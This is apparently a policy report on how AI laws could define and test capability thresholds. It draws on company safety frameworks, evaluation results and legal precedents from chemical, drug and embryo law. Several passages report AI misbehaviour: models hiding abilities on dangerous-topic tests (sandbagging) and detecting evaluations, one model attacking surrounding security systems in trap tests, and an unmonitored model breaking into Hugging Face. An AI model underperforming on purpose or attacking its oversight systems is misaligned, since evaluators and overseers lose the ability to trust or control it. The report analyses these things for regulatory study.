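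That answers the complaint that the bill covers too much, but not the complaint that nobody can tell what it covers. A threshold can be both early and clear, as the 10^25 pause shows. The sponsors would also have to acknowledge openly that a ban on possessing any model that can hack or speed up AI research might remove the models that researchers would use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The early summary suggests a way to avoid this conflict. It has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could alter a forbidden model and keep the rest.

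The wording matters more because individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Bernie Sanders's Senate office compares to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison offers little help with drafting, because a law on nuclear weapons can name a device and its materials. Schlangen adds that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means seeing a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. An engineer who only suspected that a model might acquire one of the six characteristics, and kept training it, could risk prosecution.

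Once the department exists, companies would submit plans before development and get its approval before public deployment. In the months before that, they would face the criminal penalties with no regulator to consult. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. When asked how it would work, he referred to the earlier bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it.

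Drafters could keep the early threshold and still give fair warning by separating the duty to report from the risk of prison. A developer would have to report a model as soon as it showed one of the six characteristics, but would risk prison only if it continued after the department had identified the model in writing and ordered a halt. The letter Anthropic received in June made clear which models it covered, although Anthropic had many complaints about it.

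## How anyone can tell that a capability threshold has been crossed

Before a department can order a developer to stop work on a model, someone has to establish what the model can do. They must choose the test tasks, decide how much help the model gets, and set the score that counts as crossing the threshold. AI companies have more practice at this than governments, because several of them have made if-then commitments that tie stricter safeguards to particular abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Nine months later, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, still listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the open questions in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

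### From a tolerable risk to a pass mark

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the ways a model could lead to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the resulting risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold.

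Other industries already set such limits. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

An invented example shows how the method could work for AI. Suppose a government will accept an extra chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that somebody uses a certain model to cut off a city's electricity. Analysts estimate that four criminal groups a year would try, that 5% of them would get past the developer's filters, and that 1% of successful break-ins at a power company would cause a blackout. If *s* is the share of attempts in which the unfiltered model breaks in, the extra risk per year is about

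4 × 0.05 × 0.01 × *s* = 0.002 × *s*

This reaches 1 in 1,000 when *s* is 0.5. The testers would therefore build simulated networks that resemble a power company's, turn the filters off, and set the pass mark at 50%.

The pass mark depends on all the other estimates. If the filters stop 90% of the groups instead of 95%, it falls to 25%. If the attack becomes so cheap that 40 groups try it, the pass mark falls to 5%. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters, and the pass mark falls to 2.5%. So a capability threshold can become wrong when attackers or safeguards change, even if the test still measures the ability perfectly.

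Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, so they want a risk limit to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, an analyst who halved the chance of a blackout would raise the pass mark to 100%, so only a model that never failed could reach it. In 2024, however, companies mostly made the opposite error by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and ignoring how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Even rough estimates help, because critics can see which number they disagree with.

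### The thresholds that companies have written

OpenAI has the most developed threshold for hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to produce zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity level against "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

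This wording is much more specific than "serious risk", but a tester still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote sets the baseline for comparison as a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The superintelligence bill, by contrast, forbids "uplift" in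 weapons design without specifying what to compare the model with.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has two branches. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Under the policy, doubling means that two normal years of progress fit into one. If a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of its use, the gain is ninefold, so a year at double the pace brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Without that explanation, a developer might have thought that an 18-fold gain was enough.

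Other companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its Critical level for AI research at a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as of September 2025, a model reached the first cyber level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was similar but limited to attackers with low to medium resources. The levels for AI research covered progress well above historical rates and the ability to do, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Wording based on expected harm is closer to what a legislature cares about, but testers can't apply it without a risk estimate like the one for the blackout.

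Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for hacking, although Mythos 5 is good at it. A company's thresholds can therefore leave out the ability that most worries the government, which in June 2026 was hacking.

### What happened when models came close

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model had crossed the biological threshold that required them. It had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed release under ordinary safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the doubt was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. These now include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who report ways around them, and tighter security for the model's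 weights.

Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. This is reasonable, but a company that can amend its safeguards a week before they apply is much less constrained than one that needs a regulator's permission.

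OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026 with the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert-led assessments in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. The model also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

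Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The framework permits release despite a Critical rating once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One piece of evidence for the safeguards was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, so the actual success rate should be lower, but the framework does not state how low it has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

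OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that nobody was monitoring the model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A safeguard that starts only after a test finds a dangerous ability offers no protection during the test. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to computing costs, for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 18, the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

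Anthropic has changed its policy more often, and its own log records what it reworded or dropped.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggers stricter safeguards, only more testing | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Tests no longer need a fixed safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale | Nobody could confidently predict how large the margin should be |
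| February 2026 | Safeguards that it had promised to adopt whatever its rivals did become recommendations for the whole industry | A developer that pauses alone may leave less careful ones to set the pace |
| May 2026 | New wording for the higher biological threshold | To match the feared route to harm more closely |
| July 2026 | The AI-research threshold excludes a steady pace of progress, even if it would be far slower without AI | A steady pace gives no strong reason to expect acceleration |

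The February change is the most serious for anyone who hoped voluntary thresholds would hold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

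The July change is easier to defend. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress without making it any faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, so it excludes this case. But it made the clarification only after such a case had become worth arguing about. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.

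The difficulty remained after an outside check in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before resembles the second branch of the threshold, but it covered well-specified tasks. The threshold concerns capability as a whole and compares its rate of improvement with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

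### How quickly models outgrow their tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer show which is better or how much further their abilities extend. When OpenAI assessed Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so the test also partly measured its ability to discover flaws, which went beyond the original design.

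The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar jump on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI had hardened this one and not planted a way in. With their safeguards off and no human help, both models took it over in every run they completed, doing original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and until April 2026 no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended range.

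AISI notes that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, but nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. If a law covered any model that can "take control of a defended company network", a developer could argue that a hardened network with no one on duty is not defended. A drafter could prevent that argument by stating whether the test includes live defenders. The low cost also affects the route to harm, because many more groups can afford an attack that costs less than a plane ticket.

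METR measures a model's general ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software.

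At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. A test meant to last a year would therefore need tasks ten times as long as the best model can now manage. If the horizon is now 27 hours, those tasks would take a person 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Paying several skilled people to attempt enough of them would be slow and expensive, and the results might arrive after the next model. A statute that names a particular test will therefore go out of date sooner than one that names an ability and lets testers replace the tasks.

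### Why a low score may be wrong

Suppose the testers in the blackout example have 20 simulated networks, and the model breaks into 8 of them. Its score is 40%, below the pass mark of 50%. Another team then gives the same model better tools, lets it keep notes and trains it briefly on similar problems, and it breaks into 12. Its score is now 60%, and by the earlier formula the extra risk rises from 0.08% a year to 0.12%, above the limit of 0.1%. The difference comes from elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

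Chance adds to the uncertainty. With eight successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so even the first result did not show that the model was below 50%. Running 400 attempts at the same success rate would narrow the range to about 35% to 45%. The result would look more reliable but still be wrong, because extra attempts with poor tools only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with those tools.

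Weak elicitation has occurred in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or having it answer many times and keeping the best attempt. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Its first policy had said testers should use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, but it replaced this with a general duty to match the effort expected of likely attackers. The new standard is closer to the real concern, which is what attackers could get a model to do, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

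A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. Both did, while their scores on harmless subjects held up. The experiment showed that models can selectively hide an ability when told to, but it did not show that they do so on their own. Anthropic now declines to guarantee that it can always rule out dangerous sabotage by its models, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

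The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set traps in which a model was given a very hard hacking task and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, and OpenAI had trained it to respect such limits, but the result would also have been zero if Astra had recognised the traps.

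A high score on a test of ability deserves more trust than a low one, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot fake success at a task such as breaking into a computer system. This holds only for new problems, since a model may have memorised solutions to old ones. Testers can also try to undo deliberate failure by training the model further. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), on models trained to hide an ability unless the request contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the hidden skill often restored it. For a task such as designing a pathogen, however, testers may not have good examples and may not want to create them.

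### Who should have to prove it

Because of these errors, whether a model that scores 40% is covered depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that the model has crossed the threshold, the model is not covered. If the developer must prove that it hasn't, the model is covered until the developer produces better evidence, because 20 attempts are too few.

Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense because they are best placed to produce the evidence and would otherwise have little reason to pay for strong elicitation. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved in this direction on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write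 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that AI cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but it is hard to show that a model lacks one, because repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right method. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangers, so a rule that treats a threshold as crossed whenever doubt remains will eventually cover almost every leading model. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads to more monitoring, but not if it leads to a prison sentence.

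A law could reduce the problem by setting two pass marks. In the example, better elicitation multiplied the score by 1.5, so a cautious drafter might divide 50% by 1.5 and set a lower mark at 33%. A model below 33% would be exempt, and one at 50% or more would be covered. A developer whose model scored in between could either adopt the safeguards or pay an outside team to run stronger tests. The model that scored 40% would fall in this middle range, and the stronger tests would raise its score to 60%. The factor of 1.5 is a guess, and Anthropic gave up its own fixed margin because it could not justify the number. But a rough margin that testers revise as they learn is better than assuming that the first score is correct.

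Someone also has to judge the evidence. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to assess the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. Because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold before the automatic review applies, outsiders have the least say when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

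Outside reviewers need access as well as independence. In METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the facts behind them. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence could at least decide on the full record, even if the public could not read it.

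### One general measure instead of many tests

Because tests wear out so quickly, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that does not depend on tasks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, known as the loss:

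loss = the average of −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave each correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

OpenAI published its own loss figures for the first time. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But he did not say what the first limit should be, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide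 limits on AI models* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed agreed limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

A model's loss has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike a test score, it has no ceiling that current models have reached. It also corrects a flaw in compute thresholds, because a more efficient training method lowers the compute total but does not make the loss worse. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, thought the measure "directionally much better than just compute" but doubted that it was exactly the right one.

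Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

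The evidence for the first objection is strong. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with an index of capability that Anthropic calculates.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

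Checking the figure would also be hard. OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and Anthropic uses its own code too. Keeping the text private helps prevent contamination, but outsiders can then compare only how fast each company's loss falls, not the figures themselves. A common limit would need a shared set of text that no developer had trained on, probably held by an independent body. It would also need a unit such as loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

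Even a well-measured loss would not show whether a model is dangerous. For example, Moonshot's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill would not change the loss recorded when initial training ended. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and METR found the last of these very hard to interpret in October.

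## Clauses that cover what has not been invented: weapons, drugs, chemicals and embryos

Testers can measure only the abilities they think to test for. Lawmakers in other fields have also worried about unforeseen dangers, and some wrote clauses that can cover an invention without describing it. Such a clause may depend on what people intend to do with the invention, how closely it resembles something already on a list, or simply whether it is new. Where a law has no such clause, a court may still find that the existing wording covers the invention.

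### Purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans all chemical weapons. Its three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals and families of chemicals. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that were developed or used mainly as weapons and have little or no peaceful purpose, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. But the schedules mostly determine what countries must declare and open to inspectors.

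The ban itself rests on a definition known as the general purpose criterion. In the text reproduced by ASSET, a European project, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for "purposes not prohibited", which include industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes.

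Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, and a water company may keep tonnes of it. The same gas becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a bomb. The condition on types and quantities means inspectors do not have to rely only on the owner's stated purpose. A laboratory might need a gram of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a tonne.

The criterion mattered in March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed these agents in secret, and no schedule listed them. The ban still applied because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. In November 2019, member countries agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

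Tear gas has caused more argument, because the convention defines riot-control agents separately and has its own rule against using them in warfare. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argued that every such agent also meets the definition of a toxic chemical, so the general criterion applies to it too. Their reading follows the text closely, and without it a government could call a new incapacitating gas a riot-control agent and stockpile it in any quantity.

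An AI law could similarly forbid anyone to hold a model that can break into defended networks, except for permitted purposes such as finding and repairing flaws. This would suit a model trained only to write ransomware, but it would be a poor fit for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. A developer that intends only lawful uses may sell the same model to a hospital, a programmer and, unknowingly, a thief. The clause would then apply to the thief, whom criminal law already covers.

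The condition on types and quantities is more promising. For a model, the nearest equivalent to quantity is how many people can use it and with which safeguards. Anthropic set such a limit when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Giving forty security teams an unfiltered model is consistent with defence, but offering it as a public download is much harder to justify. A drafter would have to specify those access limits.

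No test of intention would have helped with the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI meant the model to attack another company.

### Similarity: the Analogue Act

American drug law also relied on lists, so a chemist could alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result until officials listed it. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The text of *McFadden v. United States* on FindLaw quotes its definition of an analogue, which has three parts:

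1. The chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, the two strictest.
2. The stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater.
3. A particular person claims or intends that the substance will have such an effect.

Courts treat an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug. In *McFadden*, the government accepted that it had to prove that the substance had a chemical structure substantially similar to a controlled drug's, and that it either had a similar or stronger effect or was represented or intended to have one. Without the structural requirement, a strong stimulant with an unrelated structure would count as an analogue.

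Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, under names such as "No Speed" and "The New Up". He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often sold them labeled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted him on nine counts. The judge had told jurors that, to convict, they had to find that McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with drug-like effects and meant people to consume it, but not that he knew it was a controlled substance.

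The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this was not enough. Prosecutors had to show either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which analogue he was selling and the features that made it one, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

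McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew about those features. The Court replied that the statute was unambiguous, so it did not need to choose a reading that avoided a constitutional problem. It added that even if the statute were ambiguous, a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness because it narrows the law and limits prosecutors' discretion.

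That protects a courier who has no idea what is in the packet. It does less for a chemist who knows the exact molecule and sincerely thinks it is different enough to be legal. In NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief supporting McFadden, an association of defence lawyers told the Court that appeals courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity and that scientists had no consensus on one. Chief Justice John Roberts had a related worry about defendants who know a drug's identity but not its legal status. He invited readers to guess which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

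An analogue clause could fix one weakness of naming a single model. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic left it unclear whether retrained versions and successors were covered, and adding "and any substantially similar model" might have included them. Such a clause could work well for altered copies, because light fine-tuning changes a model's weights little and engineers can compare them with the original's.

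There is no agreed measure of similarity between models that different companies train independently. A test based on design would cover too much, because nearly all leading language models use some form of the Transformer, and so do many harmless ones. A test based on weights would miss models that behave alike, because training the same design twice from different random starting points produces different weights.

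Comparing effects makes more sense, and the phrase "or greater" would cover models stronger than the one on the list. But whether two models appear similar depends on the tasks used to compare them. Two models could each solve 12 of 20 hacking tasks yet have only four solved tasks in common. By Anthropic's account, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Fable 5 on the exploit demonstration that led to the June letter, but few people would call the two models similar overall.

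A workable clause would therefore need a reference model, a set of tasks and a permitted difference in scores. Somebody would also have to keep a working copy of the reference model after its developer retired it. The clause would then be an ordinary capability threshold with a pass mark based on another model's score. SB 1047's comparison clause did not even specify a reference model.

The knowledge requirement also works poorly for AI. A drug dealer usually knows what the product does, because that is why people buy it. A developer may not know that a model can hack until someone tests it, so a law that punished only knowing violations would give developers a reason not to test. Such a law would need a separate duty to test.

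### Novelty: new chemicals and unfamiliar models

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a chemical is "new" if it is missing from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. This test requires no judgement about the chemical's purpose or what it resembles. A manufacturer must notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. Since 2016, it has also had to wait for the agency to decide on the risk. Before then, it could go ahead if the review period ended without EPA action. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites the Act as a precedent for AI.

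Being on the inventory does not show that a chemical is safe, or even that anyone has studied it. The first inventory listed about 60,000 chemicals already in use, including asbestos, without a safety review of each.

In March 2024, a federal appeals court decided a case about what counts as a "new" use of a chemical. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, treats plastic containers with fluorine, which can create PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, some of which are harmful. In December 2023, the EPA ordered Inhance to stop producing PFAS, using its power over "significant new uses" of chemicals. The court threw out the orders because Inhance had been treating containers this way for about 40 years, and the EPA's recent discovery of the problem did not make the use new. An AI law with the same wording would be hard to apply to an old model in which somebody had just found a dangerous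 ability.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a definition with an "epistemic" element, meaning that it would depend on what regulators know. The frontier category would cover poorly understood models that may pose unfamiliar risks, and a model would leave it once regulators were familiar enough with its capabilities and dangers. The paper suggests that compute thresholds of 10^26 operations were partly an indirect attempt to capture such models, because no developer was known to have trained a model with that much compute.

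If models can leave the category, the number under review need not keep growing, as it does with a fixed compute threshold, and developers have a reason to let outsiders study their models. But the paper concedes that the definition would be hard to apply. A law would need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator that sorts models by a set procedure.

Deciding which models belong in the category is difficult because new AI models appear much faster than new chemicals. The EPA reviews hundreds of new chemicals a year, while Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, many of them slightly altered copies. A drafter could limit review to new base models and copies with substantial further training. Exempting research would be riskier. The chemicals law exempts small quantities used for research, but an AI equivalent might exempt internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging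 Face break-in.

The law would also have to say when regulators understand a model. One possible test is whether they can predict its behaviour. Before running 20 new evaluations, testers could forecast the model's score on each, and the regulator could release the model from review if at least 18 forecasts were within ten percentage points of the actual scores. A model that did far better than expected would stay under review. Testers would still need new tasks and good methods for drawing out the model's full abilities, and a model that recognised the evaluations might behave predictably only during testing.

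A well-understood model can also be dangerous. By September 2026, OpenAI had learned enough about GPT-6 Astra to conclude that it could attack hardened systems, but that knowledge did not justify ending supervision of the model. An epistemic trigger is therefore best for deciding which models developers must test and report on. A capability trigger would have to take over when the tests found a dangerous capability, and regulators would need a way to reassess a model if a new tool or prompting method revealed more.

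### Interpretation: an embryo made without fertilisation

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 regulated the creation and use of human embryos outside the body. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996, scientists created Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement, putting the nucleus of an ordinary cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. This process does not involve fertilisation, so a human embryo made this way did not seem to fit the definition.

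The Act's drafters foresaw the danger of cloning and included a clause against it. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the clause prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The clause did not cover the technique scientists later developed, which used eggs.

The ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, argued that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. The High Court agreed on November 15, 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. Nineteen days later, an emergency act made it illegal to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed in March 2003 that the 1990 Act applied.

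According to the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the Lords read the words about fertilisation as specifying when protection began, not how an embryo had to be created. The Act was meant to protect live human embryos outside the body. Lord Bingham added that Parliament could not have intended to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know they were possible. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* called that claim about Parliament's ignorance "complete rubbish". The argument from the Act's purpose holds even if the critic was right about the history.

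The Lords used a test from a 1981 abortion case, which the UK Supreme Court quotes at length in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023). Under this test, courts may apply old wording to new facts if they are of the same kind as those the law already covers, or if only a wider reading would fulfil the law's clear purpose. Courts should be more reluctant to do this if the law is meant to be narrow, or if the new thing is "different in kind or dimension". They may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done.

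The *News Corp* case shows how unpredictable the result can be. The courts had to decide whether digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun*, with much the same content as the print editions, counted as "newspapers", which were free of value added tax. One tribunal said no, a second said yes, and the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court said no. The Supreme Court reasoned that in 1975 a newspaper was a printed object that people could read without a device, and that European law required a narrow reading of tax exemptions.

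A court would be more likely to extend an AI law in this way if the law stated the harm it was meant to prevent. President Biden's order described models that generally learn by self-supervision. If a dangerous model later learned in some other way, a court might treat those words as the Lords treated "fertilisation". But no court could read 10^26 operations as 10^24, so this kind of interpretation cannot extend a compute threshold.

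Courts are also slow. In *Quintavalle*, the final ruling came 16 months after the High Court's. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would double more than four times in that period. Criminal penalties are a further obstacle, because American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

In Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, Emily Jackson, a lawyer and member of Britain's embryo regulator, welcomed the ruling but warned that science could eventually strain the Act's words "beyond breaking point". Parliament rewrote the definition of an embryo five years later. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* explain that the definition now covers all live human embryos, however they are created. Ministers can also extend it by regulation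 as science develops, though not to anything containing animal DNA.

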